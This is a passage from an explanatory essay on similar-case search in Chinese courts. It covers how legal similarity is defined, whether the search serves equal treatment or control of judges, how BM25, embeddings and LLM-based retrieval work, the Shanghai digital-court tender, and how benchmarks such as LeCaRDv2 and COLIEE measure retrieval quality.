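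Judges also use the search for purposes other than finding similar cases as defined in 2020. Xu describes a judge who looked up the usual daily compensation for the loss of a lorry in that city, to save the parties the cost of proving it. In claims for punitive damages over faulty goods, courts routinely look up how many such claims the buyer has made before, to decide whether the buyer is a consumer or someone who makes a living from the claims. One buyer objected that this invaded her privacy, and the appellate court replied that the lower court was only doing its job. No rule covers whether judges may use the search in these ways.

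### Legally relevant factors

Researchers in law and computing had defined similarity precisely long before China issued its search rules. In the 1980s the American scholar Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that generated arguments about trade secrets. Ashley described each case by thirteen "dimensions", facts that tend to help one side, such as how many outsiders the owner had told about the secret. HYPO compared cases by the dimensions they shared with the problem at hand, not by their wording. One case was more on point than another if it shared all the same dimensions with the problem and at least one more.

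The method is easy to apply to Chen's suit. Cases A, B and C are invented.

| Case | Signed note | Bank transfer | Money returned the same night | Messages about a game | Police record of the game | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | ? |
| A | yes | yes | no | no | no | lender |
| B | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | borrower |
| C | yes | no | no | yes | no | lender |

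Case A shares the note and the transfer with Chen's case. Case B shares these and the return of the money, so it is a closer match than A. Case C shares the note and the messages. Since B lacks the messages and C lacks the transfer, neither is a closer match than the other, and both are worth citing. HYPO then produced an argument in three moves. Here Chen would cite C, in which the lender won despite messages about a game. Zhou would answer that no money was returned that night in C, and would cite B. Chen would reply that the police had a record of the game in B and have none here. The program didn't pick a winner, and it didn't need to, because a judge learns more from seeing the best case for each side and the facts that distinguish them than from a single similarity score.

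The objection is that whoever chooses the columns has already done much of the work of deciding which cases are similar. Without the column for the money's return, case B would share only the note and the transfer with Chen's case, and case A would look just as similar. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued more generally in 1987 that any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others, so an earlier case can govern a later one only under some prior rule about which respects matter.

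Guiding Case 24, by far the most cited in Xu's sample, illustrates the objection. A car hit an elderly pedestrian on a crossing and seriously fractured one of her bones. Assessors attributed 25% of the injury to her existing condition, which included osteoporosis, but the court did not reduce her compensation because being frail was not her fault. If the deciding fact is that the victim did nothing wrong, the case also covers a child who injures someone's eye with a twig. A court faced with that injury refused to apply it because there had been no traffic accident. If the deciding fact is that compulsory motor insurance was paying, the refusal is right, and several courts have defended a narrow reading on that ground. Judges have also distinguished brittle bones, as a normal part of ageing, from diseases such as dementia, and have cut compensation by as much as 80 or 90% for victims with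 serious conditions. All these judges could correctly say that their facts were different, but the wording of Guiding Case 24 didn't specify which differences mattered.

The choice of which cases count as similar starts even earlier, when the first court writes down the facts. Yang's *指导性案例中的案件事实陈述及其编撰* treats the facts in a judgment as a statement that the court has constructed and that later judges must start from. If an earlier court thought it irrelevant that the money was returned the same night, it may have left that fact out of the judgment, and a search would then miss it.

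Yang (2022) argues in *类案适用的司法论证* that a judge can't rely on the analogy alone. The judge must state the general rule that makes the shared facts matter, explain the choice of that rule, and answer objections that the cases differ in an important way or lack an important similarity. If the considerations are evenly matched, the judge must weigh them openly. The losing side can then challenge the choice of factors on appeal, like any other legal claim. This method seems right, and it improves on a fixed list of factors, which judges can turn into a checklist. For example, Guiding Case 15 made three companies liable for one another's debts because their staff, business and finances had all become mixed, and some judges have since refused to impose joint liability unless all three kinds of mixing are present.

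Reasons can justify a court's choice of similar cases only if the losing side can read them. Chinese courts often reject a guiding case in one sentence saying that its facts were different, and the search report stays in the closed part of the file. In software that scores similarity, this choice is harder to see because it is built into the training data and settings.

### Equal treatment or control of judges

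The Supreme People's Court says that similar-case search serves to unify the application of the law and raise the courts' credibility. One reading is that this is fairer to litigants, who should get the same result as others in the same position and be able to predict it before they sue. Sixth Tone defends the search duty on these grounds and adds that it leaves less room for arbitrary rulings. The Supreme People's Court Monitor stresses that judges were already using earlier cases to fill gaps in the statutes before the rule existed. In 2018, Yuan saw a judge's assistant at the Supreme People's Court rebut a contrary ruling from another of its divisions point by point, though no rule required it.

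Xu also sees a modest system of case law emerging. Before guiding cases existed, judges who cited an earlier decision risked an appeal on the ground that China isn't a case-law country. In 425 of the cases or series that Xu studied, judges openly discussed a search or the cases it found, and most were not required to.

The rival reading is that the search exists mainly to help the court hierarchy control its judges. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law, and Yuan debated this in *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts*, after Yuan's account appeared. To Clarke, the practice looked like "a bureaucratic machine striving for error reduction". In a system of precedent, an old decision is a reason to decide the same way now, so the Chinese preference for cases from the past three years suggested to him that the real worry was two courts contradicting each other at the same time. Court staff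 also did nearly all the searching, though the parties' lawyers could have done it at their clients' expense, and Clarke inferred that judges didn't welcome outside input.

Yuan agreed that internal consistency was arguably the Court's main motive but explained the lawyers' absence differently, saying that few have learned to use cases and that those who have see courts ignore their work. The control reading also has support from inside the court system. Hu and Yu (2008), in *案例指導制度若干重大疑难争议问题研究*, described case guidance as an important means by which higher courts direct lower ones, and traced it back to 1953. Hu Yunteng headed the Supreme People's Court's Research Office when the guiding-case rules came out in 2010. China Justice Observer lists supervising judges as a main purpose of the search system, alongside applying the law uniformly.

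The three-year preference is weaker evidence that similar-case search is a way of controlling judges than Clarke suggests. Chinese law changes quickly, a recent case is more likely to apply the current statute, and guiding cases are exempt from the preference. The rules on departing from earlier cases are stronger evidence. At the Supreme People's Court, a panel that disagrees with an earlier line of cases has to take its case to a meeting of colleagues. Across the country, a judge's use of the Library counts in evaluation, while the parties never see the search report. These are ways for an organisation to check its staff. Xu found no judgment that an appellate court had expressly overturned for departing from a guiding case, as opposed to failing to address one that a party had cited. This is consistent with control, because meetings and evaluations can discipline a judge without any appeal.

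The two purposes usually call for the same result, but not when the settled practice is wrong. If the judges in Li's court have all been crediting part-payments to principal before interest, as the judgment in her case did, a search will show the next judge a long and consistent line of cases. Equal treatment is a reason to follow those cases, but a clear rule in the Civil Code should outweigh it. In a court that mainly wants consistency, however, a judge who applies the Code correctly will have to explain why she departed from the earlier cases.

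## Building the search for similar cases

A clerk looking for cases like Ms Chen's, in which the borrower, Mr Zhou, says the loan was a gambling stake, can read perhaps a few dozen judgments. Software can search the whole collection, but only with a crude comparison. Most systems therefore turn the pending case into a query, fetch a few hundred candidates with a fast method, re-rank them with a slower and more careful one, and show the judge the best few with the reasons for choosing them.

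The fast method runs first to save time. A careful model that took one second to compare two cases would need more than five years to compare Chen's with the 166 million judgments on China Judgments Online, but only about three minutes for 200 candidates. However, re-ranking can't recover a case that the fast method missed.

### Turning the pending case into a query

A pending case has no judgment yet, so the program must build its query from the complaint, the defence, the evidence and the hearing record. Chen's complaint mentions a signed note and a bank transfer. A query built from the complaint alone will fetch ordinary loan cases, because the card game appears only in Zhou's defence. The court should search again once the defence is on file.

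A whole case file also makes a poor query. *SG-LegalCite* (2026), a collection of Singapore judgments for testing legal search, used a language model to shorten the facts of each case to the kind of brief summary a practitioner would use. The model also extracted the legal principle behind each citation. Fixed rules do this badly because judges rarely state a principle in one self-contained sentence. Legal experts checked a sample of the results.

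A program can also search by legal question. Vishnuprabha, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* that lawyers look for cases with the same legal issue, even if the facts differ. For example, they pair the appeal of a convicted member of parliament with that of a man who lost his bail after his lawyer asked for an adjournment, since both concern the suspension of a sentence during an appeal. Their program uses a language model to write legal questions from the facts, then searches with those questions. It did well, but they tested it on only 50 judgments and 15 queries.

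Much research avoids the problem of unfinished cases by searching with finished ones. In COLIEE, an annual competition in legal text processing, the query is a finished judgment of Canada's Federal Court with its citations removed, and the program has to find the cases the judgment cited. *REAKASE-8B* (Tang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model GPT-5 to explain in 100 words how the facts and issues of each case led to the final judgment, and includes the explanation in the search. A pending case has no final judgment to explain, so a court would have to change this method before using it.

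### Matching words

The standard fast method is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a judgment by the query words it contains:

score = sum over all query words of IDF × *f* × (*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *d*/*a*))

IDF = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

Here *f* is the number of times the query word occurs in the judgment, *d* is the judgment's length in words and *a* is the average length in the collection. The collection holds *N* judgments, of which *n* contain the word. IDF (inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight than common ones. The builder sets *k* and *b*. The value of *k*, usually between 1.2 and 2, controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score. The value of *b*, usually 0.75, controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long judgments, which contain more words of every kind.

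Suppose a collection holds 100,000 judgments, of which 60,000 contain "loan" and 500 contain "gambling". The IDF is 0.51 for "loan" and 5.30 for "gambling". With *k* at 1.5, a judgment of average length that uses "loan" ten times and never uses "gambling" scores 1.11. One that uses each word once scores 5.81, so it ranks higher.

BM25 is good at finding exact terms, such as the number of a guiding case or an article of the Civil Code, and the program can easily show which words produced the match. A BM25 search for "gambling" misses a judgment that describes mah-jong and stakes but never uses the word. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the program first has to split the text, and a wrong split can lose a match.

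The formula also counts words without regard to what the sentence asserts, so "The court finds no evidence of gambling" matches as strongly as a finding that the parties gambled. This helps in fetching candidates, since Chen's judge needs both kinds of case. But a judgment that mentions gambling only in a list of the defendant's old convictions scores just as high.

### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings find cases that use different words for the same thing. The program computes one for every judgment in advance, computes another for the query, and measures how closely the two lists of numbers agree. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two lists **a** and **b**, it is

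cos(**a**, **b**) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … ) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

where |**a**| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in **a**. A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. If the query is (2, 1, 2) and a judgment is (2, 2, 1), the top line is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and each length is 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. For a judgment at (1, 2, −2) it is 0. Real embeddings are much longer, and no single number in them has a meaning that a judge could read.

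Developers adapt a general embedding model to law by showing it examples. Tang and colleagues and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025*, use the same method. For each query, the model receives one relevant case and several irrelevant ones, and training reduces the quantity

loss = −ln( *e*^(*s*/*t*) / (*e*^(*s*/*t*) + sum over irrelevant cases of *e*^(*r*/*t*)) )

where *s* is the query's similarity to the relevant case, *r* its similarity to an irrelevant one, and *t* a setting that controls how sharply the model separates them. Some of the irrelevant cases are random, while others are "hard" because they look similar to the query. With *t* at 0.1, a relevant case at 0.8, a hard one at 0.7 and a random one at 0.2, the three terms are about 2,981, 1,097 and 7. Nearly all the pressure on the model therefore comes from the hard case.

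Choosing hard irrelevant cases for training can introduce a legal mistake, because COLIEE treats a case as relevant only if the judge cited it. If the judge overlooked a good precedent, the developers may use it as a hard irrelevant case, and training will then push it away from the query. The problem would be worse in China, where judges seldom cite the cases they rely on.

A good embedding places "mah-jong for money" near "gambling". It also helps with the gap that *GLIER* (2026) describes between queries, which are often stories in everyday language, and judgments, which use formal legal terms. But embeddings are weak on detail. Li's judgment and Chen's would still lie very close together, and dates, sums and negations can have little effect on the result. The judge also can't tell from a similarity of 0.89 why the program chose a case.

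### Why long judgments cause trouble

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and most embedding models can accept only a limited number of them. Tang and colleagues worked with Canadian cases that averaged between 5,600 and 6,800 tokens, with the longest nearly 128,000, but limited their model's input to 2,048. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026) gives 4,000 to 60,000 words as the typical length of a case. A program that cuts off what doesn't fit keeps only the start of the judgment. In a Chinese judgment, the start covers the parties and their claims, and the court's reasons come near the end, so they may be cut.

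Newer models can process far more text at once. The one that Nguyen and colleagues used for summaries accepts about 131,000 tokens. But an embedding has a fixed size, so 1,000 words of facts and a judgment of 20,000 words become lists of numbers of the same length. Vishnuprabha and colleagues regard this as a cause of lost information and wrong results. The sentence about the card game may be one of several hundred in the judgment, all represented by the same list.

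One remedy is to split each judgment into paragraphs and compare them separately, as a model called BERT-PLI does. That preserves detail, but two judgments may then match on a routine paragraph about court fees. Another is to summarise each judgment. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model condense each case under five fixed headings, from the introduction to the court's conclusion. This raised the share of cited cases that appeared in the first 200 results from 74% to 78%, although the share in first place fell slightly. A summary can also leave out the fact that matters. Tang and colleagues allow 50 words for the facts of a case, and a summary of Chen's loan at that length could easily cover the note, the transfer and the interest but omit that the money came back the same night.

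### Models that use a judgment's structure

An ordinary embedding model treats a judgment as one run of text. SAILER, a Chinese model from 2023, uses the judgment's division into parts. In training, it has to reconstruct the court's reasoning and decision from an embedding of the facts. This is harder if the embedding keeps irrelevant details, such as the weather, but loses relevant ones, such as the defendant's age, so the model learns to keep the facts that courts act on. At search time it needs only the facts, so it suits pending cases much better than a method that needs the judgment.

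The model learns relevance from what earlier courts treated as relevant. If judges in a region have routinely ignored the return of money on the same night, the reasoning in their judgments won't depend on it, and training won't push the embedding to preserve it. This is hard to notice because the search still returns plausible loan cases. Tang and colleagues add that SAILER cuts off long texts, so it also has the problem with length.

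The choice matters more when the result goes straight into a draft than when a judge sees ten results and can discard a bad one. *JUSTICE* (2026), a system that writes judgments, uses a model of this kind to fetch only the most relevant precedent. It then uses that precedent's facts, charge, articles of law, prison term and fine as a reference for the new text.

### Case elements extracted by a language model

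A program can also have a language model extract the case elements first and compare those. Like a lawyer working on a criminal case, *GLIER* infers the likely charges and their legal elements, such as a joint intentional act or an armed brawl, from the facts and uses them to help rank earlier cases. This brings the search closer to the legal question. But if the model infers the wrong charge, it will look for the wrong precedents. The same danger exists in civil cases such as Chen's.

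Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Legal case retrieval method via case information reformulation using large language model*, use a language model to rewrite each criminal case as a set of smaller facts, which avoids depending on a single label. Each fact consists of its elements, the statute's description of the offence, and the chain of acts. The elements include the type of offender (such as a minor), the charge, the act, the objects involved, the consequences, any settlement, and circumstances that affect the sentence.

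Their program then finds the best match for each act in the new case and adds up the scores. Suppose a defendant stole a car and hit a guard, and an earlier case also involved two acts. If the theft has similarity scores of 0.9 and 0.3 with the earlier acts, and the blow 0.2 and 0.8, the program adds 0.9 and 0.8 to get 1.7. A long judgment about several crimes can therefore score well on the parts that match, and the other parts don't lower its score.

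In their tests, removing the chain of acts lowered ranking quality by 5.5 points on a 100-point scale, removing the statute's description lowered it by 2.2, and removing the elements lowered it by only 1.0. So a list of elements may add little once the program has a record of who did what in which order. The finding comes from criminal cases, though, and may not carry over to a loan dispute, where the order of events is often simple and the argument is about what the money was for.

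Commercial systems use ready-made lists of dimensions by which a judge can look for similar cases. Faxin, a Chinese legal database, advertises at least 15,000 of them for 400 causes of action and crimes, or about 38 for each on average. A judge can read and question such a dimension, unlike a number in an embedding. However, an unusual defence may have no dimension of its own, and then the search can't use it. The language model also makes extraction errors.

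### Merging and re-ranking the candidates

Word matching and embeddings fail in different ways, so builders often run both. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026), an entry in COLIEE, combined the two lists into one pool that held 99.1% of the cited cases in its development data. In an earlier entry that *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* describes, BM25 alone found 76 to 85% of the cited cases in its first 100 to 200 results. The two tests used different data and probably different pool sizes, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a system that misses a fifth of the right cases at the first step is unlikely to produce a good final list.

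The program then has to merge two rankings whose scores have different scales. *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) adds them as α × BM25 + (1 − α) × cosine, where α is a number between 0 and 1. But BM25 has no upper limit, while the cosine never exceeds 1. With a BM25 score of 5.81, a cosine of 0.89 and α at 0.5, the BM25 score contributes more than six times as much as the cosine, despite their equal weights. The builder must rescale the scores first or use only the ranks. Reciprocal rank fusion uses the ranks, usually giving a case 1/(60 + its rank) for each list and adding the results. A case that is fifth in both lists gets 0.031 and ranks above one that is first in one list and fortieth in the other, which gets 0.026.

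Re-ranking can use much more than these two scores. The 2026 entry with the combined pool also counts how often other judgments cite each candidate, because a frequently cited case is more likely to be cited again. This is sensible in a competition to predict citations, but it is a doubtful guide for a judge because a frequently cited case isn't necessarily a similar one. Counting citations would push Guiding Case 24 up the list in accident cases where its facts barely fit.

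In Nguyen and colleagues' system, one embedding model picks 200 cases, two others re-rank them, and the three vote on the final list. The team used a more thorough method for a related task, finding the paragraph of an earlier case that supports a decision. BM25 selected some paragraphs, and other models read each one together with the decision. A language model then received all the remaining candidates at once, with instructions to choose the paragraph that gave the reasoning and avoid the one that merely stated the order. The chosen paragraph can also show a judge why a case is on the list, so the judge doesn't have to read 40 pages to find out.

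Vishnuprabha and colleagues used a language model to write explanations, which legal experts reviewed. This saves time, but the model may give a convincing explanation of why a case is similar that differs from the reason the embedding ranked it first. Quoted passages are safer, and a table of the matching and differing elements is better because the losing side can also use it to argue its case.

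### The Shanghai specification

Shanghai's courts have described in unusual detail what they want a similar-case search to do. Their tender for the second phase of the city's "digital court" cites a Party opinion from February 2025 and gives the contractor 12 months to build the software, so it describes planned software. Most of the tender concerns other tools, including alerts for errors in judgments. Work on the digital court began in 2023 with the supervision of trials, and the courts now want to help judges as they decide cases.

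The program first uses a language model to break down the judge's case file into claims and "facts and reasons", the heading under which a Chinese complaint gives the plaintiff's account. A model from Faxin then compares these with the guiding and reference cases in the national case library, apparently the People's Court Case Library, and scores each case. The program drops cases that score under 70 and lists first those that are similar in all three of facts, claims and disputed issues.

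The judge sees this priority list alongside a list of cases with similar facts and another of cases with similar claims. Each entry shows the case number, name, degree of match and type of case. Opening an entry shows the full judgment, with the passages that produced the match highlighted, next to the parties, cause of action, sum and disputed issues of the judge's own case. Judges can also search with a passage they type in themselves. A parallel search covers a national service where judges ask and answer legal questions, and ranks answers from Shanghai courts above those from elsewhere.

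The highlighting and the side-by-side view are good choices because they let a judge check a match without trusting the score. The separate lists also help, but none is for cases that share only the disputed issue. The suit over the undelivered car is such a case, since it shares with Chen's only the question of a hidden gambling debt. The Shanghai design could show it to Chen's judge only if its facts or claims also counted as similar.

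The query has the weakness described earlier, because the claims and the plaintiff's account leave out Zhou's defence. A separate tool in the tender extracts the disputed issues once both sides have filed and updates them during the hearing. The search presumably uses these issues, so its results should change after the defence arrives, but the tender doesn't specify when the program must search again.

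Another tool extracts more than 1,000 elements for 14 types of case, storing each value with the original text. Judges can correct the values, and the contractor is to use their corrections to improve the model's instructions. The 14 types include bank loans but not private loans like Li's and Chen's. Xiao, Ji and Niu (2024), three members of a Shanghai district court, had recommended much the same direction in *从经验理性到数字理性*. They listed problems in existing systems with data, information processing, algorithms and the citing of results, and proposed building the search on the Case Library and maps of case elements.

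The 70-point limit is the least explained part. A score of 70 has no fixed meaning. If Faxin replaces its model with one that gives lower scores, fewer cases will pass even though neither the law nor the library has changed. The library is also small, so an unusual dispute may well have no case above the limit. The panel showing the number of cases found leaves out zeros, so a judge who sees no figure could conclude that no similar case exists, even if the best one scored 69.

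### How the weights decide what the judge sees

The tender requires similarity in several dimensions but gives no weights for them. Suppose Chen's judge uses an invented system that scores wording and case elements, each out of 100, and drops cases under 70. Case A is an ordinary loan with a note and a transfer, and the lender won. Its text is very close to Chen's, but no one mentioned gambling. In case B, the borrower proved that the "loan" was a gambling stake, and the lender lost. The judge wrote in a different style.

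| | Wording | Elements | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A (lender won) | 90 | 40 | 65 | **75** |
| Case B (borrower won) | 60 | 90 | **75** | 69 |

With equal weights, the judge sees only case B. With 0.7 for wording and 0.3 for elements, the judge sees only case A. The collection, the texts and the two similarity scores are the same, but the judge starts from a case that favours Zhou in one system and Chen in the other. Both cases pass only if the weight on wording is between 0.60 and about 0.67. A cut-off of 60 points would show both cases with either set of weights.

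Setting the weights is therefore a legal choice about which resemblance matters, even if an engineer does it to improve a test result. Learning the weights from examples doesn't remove that choice, because somebody had to label the examples. The scoring rule written for LeCaRD, a Chinese collection for testing case search, gives an earlier case 3 points if both its legally decisive facts and its general circumstances resemble the query. According to Wang and colleagues, it gives 2 points if only the decisive facts do, and 1 if only the circumstances do. That ranking favours case B. It is probably the better rule for judges, and it agrees with the strict reading of the 2020 definition.

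Every search involves weights, even when a judge just filters by cause of action and reads the first ten results, but that judge knows which filter it was and can change it. The Shanghai judge gets a degree of match and highlighted passages, and can't tell what a different weighting would have brought up. A court could fix much of this with little effort by showing the best case in each dimension before it applies any cut-off, so that A and B both appear, with the reason for each. It could also put the weights and the model's version in the search report, since a score of 75 can't be checked without them. The 2020 rules already require the judge to record the platform and the method.

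## Testing whether the search finds the right cases

A judge who uses a search program sees the cases it returned but not the ones it missed, so a few good results don't show that the program works. Developers therefore test it on old cases that somebody has already labeled. A test set consists of query cases that stand in for pending ones, a pool of candidate cases to search, and labels that mark which candidates are relevant to each query.

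### Precision, recall and NDCG

Precision is the share of the returned cases that are relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant cases that the program returned. Suppose experts know of four cases relevant to Ms Chen's loan suit. The program returns five cases, and two of them are among the four. Precision is 2/5, or 40%, and recall is 2/4, or 50%. Researchers often combine the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

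which here gives 0.44.

Now suppose a judge reads the other three results and finds that one of them is relevant too, although nobody had labelled it. Three of the five results are now relevant, and there are five known relevant cases, so precision and recall both become 60%, even though the program has not changed. With incomplete labels, a good program can score below a worse one because it found relevant cases that nobody had labelled.

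Both measures ignore the order of the results. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives each case points for relevance and counts them for less further down the list:

DCG = sum over positions *i* of points / log₂(*i* + 1)

NDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible order

Suppose the four known cases are worth 3, 2, 2 and 1 points, and the program ranks the 3-point case second and a 2-point case fourth. DCG is 3/1.58 + 2/2.32 = 2.75. The best order would give 5.69, so NDCG is 0.48. If the same two cases came first and second, NDCG would rise to 0.75, while precision and recall would stay the same. A judge who reads only the top two or three results would then see both cases instead of missing the 2-point one.

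### Labels from experts

The Chinese test LeCaRD, from 2021, has 107 criminal queries with 100 candidates each and covers 20 charges. *LeCaRDv2* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2023) expanded it to 800 queries on 50 charges and 55,192 candidates, drawn from 4.3 million criminal judgments. Because experts couldn't read all 44 million possible pairs, BM25, an embedding model and a comparison of the statute articles cited picked 100 candidates per query, and three prize-winning programs from an earlier contest cut these to 30. Forty-one experts in criminal law labelled these, three to each query. They compared the facts that define the crime, the circumstances that affect the sentence and any procedural dispute before giving an overall grade.

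A lawyer can recognise a relevant case that no court has ever cited, which is a strong argument for expert labels. In China there is hardly an alternative, because judgments rarely cite the cases behind them. But on average about 21 of the 30 labelled candidates counted as relevant. This high share suggests that many more relevant cases lie outside the 30, and a program gets no credit for finding those. BM25 also helped choose the 30, which probably inflates its score.

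The experts often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Li and colleagues regard this as a sign of high quality, but it is usually considered moderate. Each expert received $6.60 for comparing one query with 30 judgments, which is too little to pay for very careful reading. The final label is the average of three opinions, so a case the experts disagreed on may get the same label as one that all three rated in the middle of the scale.

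Experts tend to disagree on the hard cases. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) examined programs that detect when a French court applies a statute without citing it. The experts had disagreed on 45 of the 66 passages that one program wrongly flagged. In 37 of the 66, the statute's wording appeared, often because a party's claim or a contract echoed it, but the court hadn't applied the statute.

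The queries can be faulty. Li and colleagues extracted the facts section of each judgment by matching fixed phrases. In *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence*, Hou, Ye and colleagues (2025) found errors in such phrases in about 10% of the judgments they analysed, so some queries may lack facts or include part of the court's reasoning.

### Labels from citations

The other common method treats a case as relevant if the court cited it. This records what the judge relied on and takes almost no labelling work. *DALDALL* (2026) describes CLERC, an American collection of 1.84 million federal case documents with 20.7 million citations, a scale at which no team of experts could label. To check the quality of *SG-LegalCite*, which also starts from citations, three experts rated 131 principles extracted from 15 judgments.

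However, judges don't cite every relevant case. *LegalPincite* (2026) notes that a few sources are usually enough to support a point. *LeCoPCR* (2025), which deals with the European Court of Human Rights, warns that courts may cite selectively or omit relevant precedents. A cited case may also have little to do with the outcome. The labelling rules in *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), a test on negligence suits, leave out cases that the court cited only as background, for the standard of review, or on an issue that didn't decide the appeal.

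Citation labels also make some programs look better than they are. The organisers of COLIEE, the Canadian competition, remove the names of cited cases from the queries. But *ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows a query that still contains the cited case's official number, its place in the law reports and the legal point for which the court cited it, none of which a judge with a new case file would have.

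Some programs also use other judgments' descriptions of a candidate case. *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law* (2026) objects that tests almost always include descriptions written after the query case, so a program tested on a 2015 dispute may get help from a 2022 judgment. Popularity is another confounder, since courts tend to cite cases that are already often cited. A builder should therefore exclude citations made after the query case and check how well a ranking by citation count alone would do.

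*Legal RAG Bench* (2026) attributes the poor labels in many legal tests to a failure to involve lawyers properly. In countries where judges cite cases, a sensible compromise is to start from citations and have lawyers read the highest-ranked results that the court didn't cite. This would correct the error in the Chen example with a modest amount of extra work.

### The main tests and their best scores

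*LegalSearchLM* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2025) used neither method for its Korean test, LEGAR BENCH. Five criminal lawyers spent a total of 70 hours drawing up categories and factors, and software then sorted the cases. In the standard version, two cases count as similar if they fall under the same one of 411 crime types, which the lawyers defined by charge and statute article. In the stricter version, they must also match on details such as the harm done, which the language model GPT-4o extracted. No lawyer checked whether the resulting pairs were similar.

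*UK-PRBENCH* (Premasiri and Ranasinghe, 2026), the newest of these tests, uses 64,284 judgments from the UK National Archives under the special licence required for bulk analysis. Each query is a paragraph with its citations masked, and the program has to find the paragraph of an earlier judgment that the query paragraph cited.

| Test | Queries | Pool | Labels | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
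| LeCaRDv2 (China, 2023) | 800 | 55,192 cases | Experts | 63% recall in first 100 |
| COLIEE 2025 (Canada) | 400 | 2,159 cases | Citations | F1 of 0.335 |
| COLIEE 2026 (Canada) | 400 | 1,848 cases | Citations | F1 of 0.422 |
| LEGAR BENCH, standard (Korea, 2025) | 411 crime types | 1.2 million cases | Charge and statute | 70% precision in first 5 |
| LEGAR BENCH, stricter (Korea, 2025) | about 15,800 | 169,230 cases | Factors extracted by GPT-4o | 35% precision in first 5 |
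| UK-PRBENCH (UK, 2026) | 4,403 | 8,739 paragraphs | Citations | 54% recall at first place |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, and sometimes two scores on the same test aren't either. *JUREX-4E* (2025) notes that researchers run LeCaRDv2 with either the full pool or a subset of 1,390 cases, which is much easier to search. The LeCaRDv2 score in the table is mainly of historical interest. It comes from plain BM25, which beat every 2023 language model tested in the first 100 results. After training on 640 of the queries, the best of those models found 82% of the relevant cases in the first 1,000 results, compared with 70% for BM25.

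In Canada, the winning entry of 2025 had a precision of 30% and a recall of 37%, according to Nguyen and colleagues. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* reports that the 2026 winner reached 42% on both. This is clear progress, although part of the gain may come from a different and slightly smaller pool. The two embedding models behind the winning entry placed 83% and 85% of the cited cases in their first 200 results but only about 44% in the first ten. Finding the cited cases is now much easier than ranking them at the top. The same is true in Britain, where the best program ranked the cited paragraph first for 54% of queries, while another had it in the first 50 for 93%.

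The Korean results depend heavily on how similarity is defined. A program that re-ranks results had the top score on the standard version. Kim and colleagues' own program had a precision of 68% on that version and 35% on the stricter one, where BM25 had 34% and SAILER, the model trained on the structure of judgments, had 22%. Exact words seem to preserve small facts that an embedding loses.

Kim and colleagues' stricter definition, though, treats two cases as different if both defendants claimed self-defence but the court believed only one. Chen's judge needs to see cases where the claim succeeded and cases where it failed, so a program tuned to this test would be wrong for her.

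### Why a developer's own score can mislead

Cho and colleagues' entry scored an F1 of 0.311 in their own tests but 0.177 in the official COLIEE test of 2026. They first attributed the drop to relevant cases missing from the candidates, changes in citation practice over time, and a badly chosen cut-off score. When they tested these explanations on their own data, none accounted for the drop. Applying a cut-off chosen on one set of queries to another, for instance, lowered F1 by only 0.007. They now mainly suspect the pool of cases, which held 1,848 cases in the official test and 9,556 in their own. They can't check this because the organisers haven't released the labels.

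Several of the researchers' findings reversed once they corrected a mistake in the testing. The cut-off seemed to reduce performance by 0.188 because they had set it with one model and applied it to another whose scores were on a different scale. An embedding model seemed useless when they gave it only the first few hundred words of each judgment. Giving it more of the text raised its recall in the first 200 results from 44% to 61%. A count of citations between cases seemed to hurt results badly because, in the training data, it included the query's own citation of the right answer. Without that citation, the count helped slightly.

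Their program found 369 of the 1,643 cited cases. Of the 1,274 it missed, half never reached the candidate list, and the other half reached it but ranked too low. Recall was 41% in tax cases but about 20% in immigration cases, so an average would have hidden how poorly the program did on immigration. It also gave a confidence above 0.9 to 598 of the 762 returned cases that were counted as errors. Some of those may have been good cases that the court hadn't cited, which can't be determined from citation labels.

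### Language models choosing precedents

A court may also give a list of search results to a language model and ask which cases matter. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test by researchers at Seoul National University and the telecoms company KT, covers this step as well as summarising judgments, extracting legal issues and analysing evidence. It tested 13 models on 1,414 items. In the precedent task, the model receives the facts of a case and a proposed selection of earlier cases, and answers yes or no to whether the selection is right. The correct cases are those the original decision cited. Three Korean attorneys reviewed the items.

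Choosing precedents was the hardest of the four tasks. The models' average F1 (the mean of the scores for "yes" and "no" answers) was 0.534, against 0.699 for summaries. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 78% of the precedent items correctly. The models did worst on items that tested for missing precedents, with an average F1 of 0.293. They answered only 33% of these correctly, whereas always giving the more common answer would have been right 76% of the time. Apparently they tended to accept selections that lacked a pertinent case, though they were better at rejecting selections that contained an irrelevant one.

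For a court, missing a relevant case is worse than including an irrelevant one, because a judge can read an irrelevant case and discard it but can't notice one that isn't there. The evidence on this point is thin because it comes from only ten source cases and 50 yes-or-no questions, and the models judged ready-made selections without searching themselves. Stronger models have come out since, so the results are a better guide to the kind of error than to how often it happens today.

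### What the scores leave out

Recall counts every relevant case equally. Suppose 20 earlier cases are relevant to Chen's suit. Nineteen are ordinary disputes about a signed note, and in the other, the money came back the same night and the borrower won. A program that finds only the 19 has a recall of 95%, but it has missed the one case that might have changed the decision.

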